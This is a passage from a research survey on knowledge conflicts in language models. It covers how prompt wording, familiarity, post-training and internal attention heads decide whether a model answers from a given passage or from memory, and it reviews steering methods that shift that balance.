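Yu and colleagues measured familiarity by counting country and city names in the Pile, the collection of 210 million documents used to train Pythia. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave its real capital instead of the city in the prompt. Models repeated an obscure city from the prompt, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, more readily than Beijing, perhaps because they already associated Beijing strongly with China.

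Fouilhé and colleagues couldn't search the training text of every model, so they estimated familiarity from general word-frequency lists. They sorted the countries by this estimate into ten equal groups, and the table shows how often six of the models gave the memorised capital in the least and most familiar groups.

| Model | Rarest countries | Most frequent countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 5.8% | 54.7% |
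| Pythia 12B | 10.9% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3 4B base | 2.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3 14B base | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.4% | 9.3% |

The effect of frequency disappears in the three largest Qwen3 models. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text (36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, against 300 billion for Pythia) may firmly store facts about even rarely mentioned countries. The word lists may also poorly reflect Qwen3's training data.

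The 14B chat model almost never gave the memorised capital with this wording, so frequency could not make a difference. The 14B base model is a better counterexample because it answered from memory about a quarter of the time for both rare and common countries.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

Counting answers misses smaller changes. If a passage lowers the probability of "Warsaw" from 99% to 55%, the model still answers "Warsaw", although the passage has had a large effect. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* therefore defines two scores that use the whole distribution of answers. The persuasion score of a passage c for a question q is

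persuasion(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) × log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. Here p(a | c, q) is the probability of an answer given the passage, and p(a | q) is its baseline probability, averaged over possible passages. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the passage doesn't change these probabilities, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

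Suppose the baseline is 90% "Warsaw" and 10% "London", and a passage changes this to 20% and 80%. The score is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36 nats.

The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score over passages:

susceptibility(q) = Σ p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

This equals the mutual information between passage and answer, which is how much knowing the passage reduces uncertainty about the answer. A low score means the answer stays much the same whatever the passage contains.

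The experiments covered 122 kinds of question, each with 50 real subjects, 50 invented subjects and 600 one-sentence passages. For Pythia 6.9B, real subjects were significantly less susceptible than invented ones on 73 of the 122 kinds for open questions and on 61 for yes-or-no questions. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, showed no such difference. Susceptibility also fell as a subject and its answer appeared together more often in the Pile, but the correlation was only −0.23, so co-occurrence leaves most of the variation unexplained.

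Passages were more persuasive when they mentioned the subject of the question. Adding "Definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive mainly for yes-no questions. The word may simply make the model more likely to answer "yes", whatever the statement claims.

The persuasion score does not show which answer a passage favours. If a model is evenly split between Warsaw and London, a passage that moves it to 95% for either city scores about 0.49 nats. To address this, *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a passage moves the distribution towards a chosen target. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much probability moves and how far. The earlier scores also use only the answer's first token, so they can fail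 to distinguish two answers that begin the same way.

### The wording of the question

Fouilhé and colleagues found that phrasing had the largest effects. They kept the false statement and changed only what followed it. In the original prompt, a question came next, marked "Q:" and "A:". In the other versions, the model had to complete a sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is" or "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

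Qwen3 14B chose the memorised capital in 0.0% of a sample of 2,000 prompts with the question format, 71.0% with the bare sentence, and 95.0% with "Of course". Qwen3 32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. The study's abstract gives the maximum change as 80 percentage points, but the body reports the 95-point change for Qwen3 14B. GPT-2 models changed by only 7 to 16 points.

The question format resembles a reading exercise, in which the answer usually comes from the text above. "Of course" usually introduces common knowledge, and here it may also have read like a correction of the previous sentence. Either would make the memorised capital a sensible continuation. Whatever the reason, the same model can appear to answer almost entirely from the text or almost entirely from memory, depending on the prompt format. The frequency and size results above all used one format, so they may partly reflect how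 each model handles that format. Fouilhé and colleagues also fed the models plain text, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply, so the size of the effect could differ in ordinary chat.

### Coherent, repeated and competing passages

A fluent passage influences a model's answer more than a bare false sentence does. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the sentence with about 120 tokens of text elaborating the same claim, all 31 models gave the passage's answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. The largest gain was in Qwen3 8B base, from 39% to 97%.

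Length alone produced a similar gain in some models. With 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, Pythia 2.8B chose the false capital 93% of the time instead of 29%. But the same text lowered the rate by 28 points in Qwen3 4B and by 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model, so supporting detail is the likelier cause of the gain outside Pythia. Stating the false capital twice raised the rate to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise found that repetition and added explanations increased reliance on the prompt, even on tasks where the model should have used its own knowledge.

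Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had already asked whether clumsy edits explained why models kept their remembered answers in substitution tests. If a program replaces "Washington D.C." with "London" as the capital of the United States, the passage still mentions the Washington Monument. Xie and colleagues asked each model a question without a passage and had it write background supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a new passage supporting a different answer. A second model checked that each text supported its answer, and Xie and colleagues dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text.

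Models often kept the memorised answer after a simple substitution but usually gave it up for a coherent passage. The next table gives memorisation ratios for prompts that also contained text supporting the memorised answer. The questions come from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

| Passages for memory / total | 0 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
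| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 91.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 72.9% |

Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias, a tendency to prefer evidence that agrees with what one already believes. GPT-4 fits this description, since it chose the memorised answer half the time when two of three passages opposed it, and about 80% of the time on the most popular subjects when the evidence was even. ChatGPT fits it less well. With one passage on each side, it chose the memorised answer 43% of the time, less than an impartial reader would, and it favoured memory only with two passages on each side.

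The order of the passages could affect the answer more than memory did. Llama 2 7B gave the memorised answer in 33% of cases when the passage supporting it came first and in 83% when that passage came last. GPT-4's answers hardly depended on the order. These models date from 2023, so the figures are historical, but the same problem can arise whenever a search returns pages that disagree.

### Real documents and wrong memories

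In most substitution tests the memorised answer is right and the passage is wrong. But people who add documents to a prompt usually hope to correct answers the model has memorised wrongly. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested that case with six existing question sets. They asked the model each question without its document, kept the questions where its answer was wrong and contradicted the document, and asked those again with the document included.

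Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B repeated their old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. Llama 2 7B gave the right answer 77.0% of the time on average and a new wrong answer 21.3% of the time, so misreading was a far more common failure than repeating the old answer.

The low figures have another likely cause besides the quality of the documents. Many of the wrong answers were probably guesses, which a model gives up easily. For example, nobody can name the main performer at "this year's halftime show" without knowing the year. The study is good evidence of what happens when a model reads about something it doesn't know, but weaker evidence about facts that a model has learned firmly and that have since changed.

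When a model kept its old answer, that answer often appeared in the document. One model had answered the halftime question with "Beyoncé", and it gave the same answer when shown a document saying that Coldplay headlined with Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama 2 7B, the old answer appeared in the document in 32% to 88% of the cases where the model kept it, compared with 5% to 28% of all conflicts. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias.

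Their experiments suggest that misreading is part of the explanation. When they masked the old answer in the documents, Llama 2 7B repeated it slightly less often but was correct about as often as before. Most of the affected replies became different wrong answers.

They also added the old answer to the end of documents, after the words "Unrelated text". On SQuAD questions, this raised the share of retained answers from 0.4% to 12.0%. Part of the increase could come from having any plausible name just before the question. A comparison with a name the model hadn't suggested would help separate that effect from the effect of repeating the model's own answer.

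### Reasoning questions and open-ended answers

*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of question in ten languages. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, first answered without a passage and then read one that contradicted their correct answer. On questions about people, places and works, the models kept the correct answer 13.4% of the time on average. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, they kept it 28.4% of the time.

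Zhao and colleagues conclude that models hold on to knowledge more firmly when it is part of a chain of reasoning. However, the reasoning questions are true-or-false, so a model that misreads the passage or guesses will often repeat its earlier answer by chance. This is much less likely when the answer is a name.

Language also made some difference. For questions about people, places and works, the models kept their answer most often in Chinese (16.4%) and least often in Afrikaans (10.7%). On the reasoning questions, English and German had some of the highest rates, above 30%, which Zhao and colleagues link to the amount of training text in each language.

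*Task Matters* found that conflicting information lowers performance more on tasks that depend more on knowledge. For example, a false claim about a city matters little when a model has to copy a sentence, but a good deal when it has to plan a journey.

Models also add facts from memory when their memory doesn't conflict with the given text. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models up to 50 short facts from a Wikipedia article and asked, "With this information, tell me about" the topic. They split each reply into single facts and counted those that didn't follow from the prompt. When the prompt contained 30 or more facts, about a third of the facts in the average reply didn't follow from it. Given four facts about the Boeing 717's engines and seats, GPT-4o added that the plane carries up to 117 passengers.

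The request didn't forbid additions, so these answers didn't violate it. They do show that a model has more chances to draw on memory in a longer, freer reply than in a one-word answer, and a reader who hasn't checked the source can't tell which details it supports.

### What post-training changes

Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the further training meant to make a model a useful assistant. In Qwen3, the share of memorised answers fell by an average of 12.7 points across the six kinds of fact. It rose by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 and fell by 5.0 points in the Reasoning versions.

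Individual results differed widely from these averages. On book authors, Qwen3 8B gave memorised answers 59.8 points less often after post-training, while Ministral-3 8B Instruct gave them 61.6 points more often. The prompt format and answer limit may have affected the comparison, since post-trained models are trained on prompts with chat markers and the Reasoning models had only ten tokens to answer.

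In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) studied instruction tuning, a common part of post-training in which a model learns from example requests and good replies. They trained Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three public collections of such examples. At points during training, they tested the models with passages that contradicted well-known facts.

Training to follow instructions made the model use the passage more at first, as one would expect, but less as training continued. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the conflicting passages rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. On passages about invented world events, its accuracy rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Scores on standard tests, including SQuAD, kept rising. Passage and memory usually agree in SQuAD, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the decline.

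Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline in reliance on the passage, using Llama 2 7B trained on the Alpaca dataset. One was that the model was memorising new facts that clashed with the test, but the decline remained after they removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals. Another was that too few examples came with a passage, but when they kept only the roughly 30% that did, reliance on the passage still rose and then fell.

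How much a model relied on a given passage depended on whether its training examples required one. If an example says that Emmy loved playing the violin and asks what Emmy played, the model needs the text to answer. If the example is about Einstein instead, the model can answer from memory. Goyal and colleagues measured this need by the probability the model assigned to the correct reply without the passage, then removed the quarter of passage examples whose replies were most predictable. With those examples removed, reliance on the passage barely fell during training.

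Their explanation depends on how training adjusts the weights. The loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and the push to raise that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. Early in training, the model does badly on examples like Emmy's. If p is 0.05 for Emmy and 0.7 for Einstein, the pushes are 0.95 and 0.3, so the Emmy examples change the weights more, and the model learns to attend to the passage.

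Once it has learned this, p might be 0.98 for Emmy and 0.9 for Einstein. The pushes are then 0.02 and 0.1, so the Einstein examples dominate. The model can raise their probability further by giving more weight to the name "Einstein", which it already associates with the violin. This shifts attention away from the passage, including on questions where the passage and memory disagree.

Goyal and colleagues proved that this rise and fall occurs in a simplified transformer with one layer and one attention head, under assumptions about the mix of examples. In Llama 2 7B, average attention to the passage also rose and then fell, but they don't claim this caused the change in answers. The experiment with the removed examples is stronger evidence for full-sized models, because it changed the suspected cause and the decline nearly vanished.

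*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found few examples that depended on earlier text in the three tuning collections it examined, and suggests that models learn from this to give the user's text less weight. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, found that models tuned on examples with supporting text used that text more and their stored knowledge less. The rarity of such examples can't be the whole explanation, though, because Goyal and colleagues still saw models' use of the given text decline when every example had a passage.

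The inversion could help explain why post-training moved Qwen3 and Ministral-3 in opposite directions, since the result depends on the mix of examples and on when training stops. This is only a guess, because the comparison doesn't include either family's post-training data, and current post-training involves much more than instruction tuning.

### Dates and recent events

A passage about recent events is likely to conflict with a model's memory, because the model's training text ends at its knowledge cutoff. But an event's date alone doesn't show whether a model can answer a question about it without the passage. Models can't recall many events from before their cutoff, and they can sometimes guess the outcome of later ones. *FutureBench* (2026) therefore combines dates with a no-context probe, in which models answer the questions without a passage. It has 1,827 questions about events before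 the cutoffs of the models tested on them, and 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs used for its six models. As expected, the models could answer few of the later questions without a passage. The earlier questions give more opportunities to test a passage against something a model has been shown to remember.

A model can also store both an old fact and its replacement. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four open models gave an outdated answer even though another prompt could produce the newer one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases. This conflict is within memory, but it also complicates tests that supply a passage, because a model that gives the current answer after reading a dated news story may have needed only the date.

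That remedy works only if the model accepts the date. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3, which would not accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. Its pre-training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as reporting "a massive case of temporal shock".

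*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a less visible case, in which the writer of a newsletter about AI asked Gemini 3 to edit an article about recent events. The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages, gave the date as November 18, 2025. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless decided to treat the article as "a purely fictional scenario" and kept editing for flow and consistency. This may do little harm in light editing, but a model that mistakes true news for fiction could be a poor fact-checker.

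These are individual reports about one model, so they can't show how common the problem is. They also differ from the substitution tests, where a reader has good reason to doubt claims such as the United States fighting Taiwan in 1917. A date later than the training cutoff should be expected in a prompt, because people nearly always use a model after its training text ends.

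## How recall and copying compete inside the network

When a prompt names London as the capital of Poland, the network usually both recalls "Warsaw" and copies "London", and both processes contribute to the two cities' final scores. Researchers need a model's weights to study this, and most have used open models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, so the details may differ in the largest current systems.

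### One prompt through the layers

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced the recalled and copied answers through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J. They used only capitals that the model could recall, and put a false capital before each question. They then set the output of a few neighbouring layers to zero, and took a large change in the probability of the model's answer to mean that those layers mattered.

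The results suggest three stages. In the early layers, feed-forward parts add stored information at the positions of the names, so the vector at "Poland" comes to hold facts about the country. Attention then carries the question to the last token, where the answer will appear. The kind of answer requested (a capital) arrives first, then the country. Finally, in the middle and late layers, attention heads bring the possible answers to the last token.

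Jin and colleagues tested where each answer comes from when a prompt contains a false sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London". In cases where GPT-2 XL answered from memory, they stopped the last token from attending to particular words. Blocking the false capital made the memorised answer more probable, and blocking the country's name in that sentence made it less probable. The network can therefore get both answers from the same sentence, copying "London" and retrieving "Warsaw" from the position of "Poland".

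When the prompt contained two statements, one naming the true capital and one a false capital, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time. The blocking experiment suggests that in this case the model copied the name from the prompt instead of recalling it, so an answer that agrees with the model's memory can still come from the text.

*Context Is Complex* (Farahani, 2024) found that Atlas, a model built to read retrieved documents, first evaluates whether a document is relevant. If it is, Atlas relies heavily on the document and often does not use its own memory.

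### The logit lens

A network normally turns only its last vector into scores for words. The logit lens applies that final step to the vector from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. Repeating this at every layer shows where the score for "London" overtakes the score for "Warsaw", or the reverse.

Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to the 31 models in their retest of the capitals experiments. At each layer l they calculated

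gap(l) = log p(passage answer) − log p(memorised answer)

and averaged it over 500 prompts. In every model family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. One of their prompts is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the memorised answer is "Apple" and the copied answer is "Google". The scores of both answers rose from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end. The copied answer began to outscore the memorised one after the fifth layer.

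The early layers may have done relevant work even if the gap there is small. Ortu and colleagues warn that the logit lens can be unreliable in early layers, which may hold information in a form that the final step cannot yet turn into the right word. Jin and colleagues also found that removing early feed-forward layers has a large effect on the answer. The logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable, which may be after the network has retrieved the information behind it.

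### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues applied the same final step separately to the output of each of Pythia 1.4B's 384 attention heads to see which city each head favoured. They call a head that favours the memorised answer a memory head, and one that favours the answer in the passage an in-context head, or context head.

Yu and colleagues then multiplied the output of one memory head, in layer 15, by −0.7. This turned the head's push towards the memorised capital into a weaker push away from it. Across all their capitals prompts, passage answers rose from 26% to 86.2%, and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. The edit also removed the effect of familiarity, so the model copied false capitals about equally often for famous and obscure countries.

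Getting the model to answer from memory was harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of memorised answers only to 50%, perhaps because much of the stored information is in the feed-forward layers.

This head seems to specialise in geography, as its weights mainly promote place names and related words. When Yu and colleagues tested the same edit on CounterFact, a collection of many kinds of fact, the model gave fewer answers from both the passage and memory, and more invalid replies.

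Ortu and colleagues found that two attention heads in GPT-2 small accounted for about 70% of the push towards the memorised answer, "Apple". These heads mostly attended to "Google", the answer in the given text, and lowered its score, rather than retrieving "Apple" from the position of "iPhone" as might be expected. Recall therefore wins in this model largely because these heads suppress copying.

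GPT-2 small originally gave the memorised answer a higher score than the copied one in 4% of cases. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by five, this rose to 50%. Similar changes to three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised the figure from 30% to 50%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated these experiments and found that GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts when no false statement came first. In many of the other cases, there may have been no firm memory for the prompt to contradict. The main findings held after they filtered the data, except that Pythia 6.9B showed little sign of the true answer at the position of the subject.

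The results were less clear-cut in Llama 3.1 8B, where one head strongly favoured copying but many heads contributed to recall. Dotsinski and colleagues also found that the copied answer's score dropped markedly when the prompt ended with a question instead of repeating the false sentence. Some of the original prompts contained the true answer in the subject's name, so the model could copy it instead of recalling it. Editing individual heads had little effect on topics that were rare in the original dataset.

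### Choosing heads to remove

Measuring a head's direct effect on the two scores may miss its effects through later layers. Activation patching tests for these indirect effects. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes.

Jin and colleagues used path patching, a more selective version of activation patching. To find context heads, they ran the model on a prompt with a false capital and recorded every head's output. They then ran it again with a placeholder instead of the false capital. Finally, they returned to the original prompt and replaced one head's output with its output from the second run, holding every other head at its original output. They measured that head's importance by the resulting change in the answer probabilities.

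In an experiment on eight models, removing the attention heads that worked against memorised answers raised the average share of those answers, on questions about capitals, from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing the heads that worked against answers from the passage raised the share of those answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

Removing heads chosen using capitals also increased memorised answers for other kinds of fact, though unevenly. The share of memorised answers rose from 18.8% to 73.7% for official languages in Llama 2 7B, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents in GPT-2 XL. Jin and colleagues did not test how removing heads affects a model's other abilities, and they note that these heads may have other functions.

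### Heads that change roles

A head is a good candidate for removal only if it keeps the same role in different prompts. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether heads do so in Gemma 2B, using two versions of each conflict about a capital. One version had a single false sentence, and the other had a coherent paragraph supporting the same false claim.

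The table shows what happened when they removed each of four influential heads. The numbers are changes in probability, in percentage points.

| Head removed | Passage answer, one sentence | Passage answer, paragraph | Memorised answer, one sentence | Memorised answer, paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
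| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

When the passage was one false sentence, removing any of these heads helped the passage answer, so all four acted as memory heads in the sense used above (Li and colleagues label them context heads). When the passage was a coherent paragraph, removing either of the last two hurt the passage answer and helped the memorised one. Those two heads changed roles even though the question and the two competing answers were the same.

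A head's effect depends on its input vector, which depends on the prompt and earlier layers. Removing an early head therefore also changes what later heads do. Li and colleagues saw this when they combined edits that each helped on their own. With coherent paragraphs, the target answer's probability was 3% in the original model, 12% after the best single edit and 24% after the best three. After ten edits it fell to 14%.

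Given these results, it is risky to choose a head using one kind of prompt and then remove it for all prompts. Removing it could have the opposite of the intended effect when a longer document makes the same claim. It could also damage ordinary recall, since removing almost any layer's attention or feed-forward part made the correct capital less probable when the prompt contained no conflict.

When the passage was a coherent false paragraph, removing almost any of these parts had the opposite effect, making the memorised answer more likely. But that answer started with a very low probability, so anything that disrupted copying was likely to raise it. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that all these parts help the model copy from the passage. The reversals in individual heads are better evidence that roles change, though the table covers only four heads in a small model.

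Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE to reduce both problems. It selects heads whose edits help across several kinds of conflict, then runs the model twice. The first run records those heads' outputs without any edits, so the outputs don't include changes that earlier edits would cause. The second run adds scaled copies of the recorded outputs.

### The context-sensitivity knob

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a signal that controls which source later layers use. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs of prompts containing a false passage, one with an instruction to ignore the passage and the other with an instruction to use only the passage. They counted a pair as correct only if the model answered both prompts correctly.

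Minder and colleagues used activation patching to find where the instruction took effect. When they copied the attention outputs at the last token in layers 12 to 16 from one version of a prompt to the other, the answer switched, in both directions. But the passage answer had a low probability until after layer 24. Layers 12 to 16 therefore probably carry the instruction that later layers use to retrieve the right answer.

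They then found a single direction in layer 16 that could act as a knob. If u is a vector of length one in that direction, the edit is

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

The first two terms remove the part of h that lies along u, and the last term replaces it with a chosen amount, c. The rest of h stays the same. Setting c to 6 favours the passage, and setting it to −6 favours memory.

With the knob and no written instruction, the specially trained model answered 83% of the pairs correctly, compared with 95% with the instruction. The same direction worked in the ordinary Instruct model, which scored 73% without extra training or examples, much better than with written instructions. The base model scored 0% without examples, but with ten examples the knob worked better than written instructions.

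Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Across versions of Llama, models that followed the instructions better also had a larger difference along this direction between the two kinds of prompt (r = 0.908).

The knob works better when the passage states the answer than when the model has to work it out. For example, it is easier to make a model accept "(5+1)/2 = 7" than to make it use "5+1 = 8" as a step in a calculation. This suggests the knob controls copying better than it makes a model reason from the passage.

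### Steering with sparse features

Changing one number in a model's internal vector can affect many unrelated things, because the network reuses the same numbers for different purposes. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, tried to make more precise edits with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate small network that rewrites the vector as a sum of features:

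h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

Each f is a feature's fixed vector, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. Most z values are zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable pattern. The simplest way to steer with a feature is to add a multiple of its vector to h, as *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes.

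SpARE, a method by Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, uses a group of features to steer a model towards the passage or its memory. It takes prompts where the two conflict, separates the cases where the model followed the passage from those where it answered from memory, and picks the features whose activity is most informative about that choice. To make the model use its memory, SpARE subtracts features associated with passage answers and adds features associated with memorised ones. To favour the passage, it does the reverse.

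In Gemma 2 9B, SpARE edited fewer than 0.05% of the features in the chosen layers. Zhao and colleagues report that it did 10% better than earlier methods of editing activations and 15% better than contrastive decoding, which adjusts the output probabilities directly.

The autoencoder doesn't capture everything the model needs. When Zhao and colleagues replaced h with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction, accuracy fell almost to zero. SpARE avoids this by keeping h and adding only the change calculated from the features.

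### A direction that transfers across conflicts

A useful steering direction should work on more than the prompts used to find it. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked for one by comparing questions with and without a conflicting passage. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without a passage, including in four other wordings, but answered incorrectly after reading the passage. The direction is

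v = average h without the passage − average h with the passage

where h is the vector at the last token. They chose the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions. Adding a positive multiple of v favours memory, and adding a negative multiple favours the passage.

Lou and colleagues compared this method with earlier ones on NQ-Swap, which pairs real questions with passages whose answers have been replaced. The table shows how often two of the four models gave only the desired answer.

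| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, towards memory | Llama 3.1 8B, towards passage | Gemma 2 9B, towards memory | Gemma 2 9B, towards passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 33.7% | 49.4% | 32.8% | 52.6% |
| Removing heads (Jin and colleagues) | 48.3% | 52.4% | 61.5% | 54.3% |
| JuICE (Li and colleagues) | 53.4% | 54.5% | 78.4% | 66.9% |
| Knob (Minder and colleagues) | 53.5% | 52.3% | 58.6% | 60.7% |
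| SpARE (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues) | 58.7% | 52.7% | 77.3% | 68.3% |
| Direction from Lou and colleagues | 56.8% | 55.5% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

All the methods had some effect, but none gave complete control. In Llama, the gains in answers from the passage were especially small. Removing heads had increased passage answers by 38.5 points in Jin and colleagues' tests on capitals, but it added only 3 points here. The models and questions differ, and Lou and colleagues may not have implemented the other methods as well as possible, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop comes from the harder passages.

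Steering with Lou and colleagues' direction also worked when the evidence for the false answer was stronger. At the highest of four evidence levels, it raised the share of replies in which Llama gave the memorised answer from 17.1% to 47.9%. At intermediate steering strengths, some replies mixed the two answers or went back and forth between them.

The same direction transferred to other datasets and kinds of fact. It also helped models use retrieved documents, long conversation histories and written rules, although the text in those tasks doesn't always contradict a stored fact. Lou and colleagues conclude that the direction represents a general preference for information in the prompt. To check whether just having a passage in the prompt explained the result, they also calculated directions from supporting and irrelevant passages. The direction from conflicting passages had the strongest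 effect.

### Decoding, control and ordinary use

Changing an answer by editing a model doesn't prove that the unedited model reaches its answers in the same way. Three claims need to be kept apart:

- A direction can be decoded if its value predicts something, such as whether the model will follow the passage.
- It can control the answer if changing its value changes what the model says.
- The model ordinarily uses it if differences that occur naturally between prompts affect the answer through that direction.

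The logit lens provides evidence that information can be decoded from the model's internal values. Scaling a head's output by −0.7 or adding a steering vector provides evidence that changing those values can control the answer, but these edits may create values that would never occur in normal use. Minder and colleagues' patching experiment comes closer to testing normal use because it copied values from real prompts, but those prompts explicitly told the model which source to follow.

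*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tested models in ordinary use by changing how authoritative a false claim sounded. One prompt says, "The grass is definitely purple," while another describes the same claim as an unverified rumour. When models then had to complete a sentence about the colour of the grass, they were much more likely to answer "purple" after the authoritative version.

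To find a direction for authority, Shih and colleagues compared authoritative and doubtful true claims. The passage and the model's memory agreed in these prompts, so the direction could not simply reflect which of two answers the model had chosen. The direction controlled how often Qwen2.5 7B answered from the passage. Adding it to doubtful false claims raised the share of passage answers from 14% to 76%, and subtracting it from authoritative false claims lowered the share from 90% to 6%.

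For the stricter test, they took each pair of authoritative and doubtful false claims and swapped only their natural values along the direction. They repeated the swap at eight layers and calculated

gap closure = [(L′ − L) + (H − H′)] / (H − L)

H and L are the original rates at which the model gives the passage's answer for authoritative and doubtful claims, and H′ and L′ are the rates after the swap. For example, if H were 90% and L were 10%, a closure of 68% would shrink the gap from 80 percentage points to about 26.

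Swaps along the authority direction closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5 7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B, while swaps along random directions did almost nothing. This is evidence that the models ordinarily use the authority direction, but the direction accounts for only part of their response to authority. A complete exchange would reverse the gap, which counts as closing 200% of it, so even in Qwen the average swap produced only about a third of the full effect. The evidence is also weaker in Llama and OLMo, where some more carefully matched control directions came closer to the authority direction's effect.

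Adding up to three more directions made the swaps much more effective, including on facts not used to find them. But the extra directions did not seem specific to authority, since sets of two directions fitted to shuffled authority labels did at least as well in all 99 trials. A set of directions can therefore control which source a model follows without representing the property researchers used to find it.

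### What transfers between questions

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the authority direction works for other facts. They made a second set of questions about what objects are made of, then mixed directions and values from the two sets in Qwen2.5 7B.

| Questions tested | Source of the direction | Source of the swapped values | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colours | Colours | Colours | 73.6% |
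| Colours | Materials | Colours | 21.4% |
| Materials | Materials | Materials | 57.4% |
| Materials | Colours | Materials | 8.5% |
| Materials | Materials | Colours | 68.4% |

Each direction worked much better on the kind of question used to find it. But values from colour questions had a large effect when inserted along the direction for materials. The two tasks seem to use similar signals for high and low authority but represent them along different directions. Average values worked about as well as values from individual prompts, so the exact values mattered little.

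In tests with questions about countries and US states, a direction that distinguished authoritative from doubtful claims had little effect on the answers when values along it were swapped at a single layer. A direction found on one set of questions separated the two kinds of claim in the other set almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. The authority of the claim changed the rate of answers from the passage by 45 to 49 percentage points, but swapping values along the direction at any single layer had an effect of at most 0.038.

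The models may still use the direction when answering about countries and states. Shih and colleagues edited only one layer at a time in this test, and even for colours, a swap at one layer had less effect than swaps at eight. They have not yet tried swaps at several layers for countries and states.

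## Tracing a single answer to its source

A reader of a RAG system's answer usually sees only a sentence and a citation, such as "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1]". They can open document 1 and confirm that it names Berlin. But the model almost certainly also learned this fact in training, so it may have written "Berlin" from memory and added the citation afterwards. A document can agree with an answer without being its provenance, which is the source that caused the answer.

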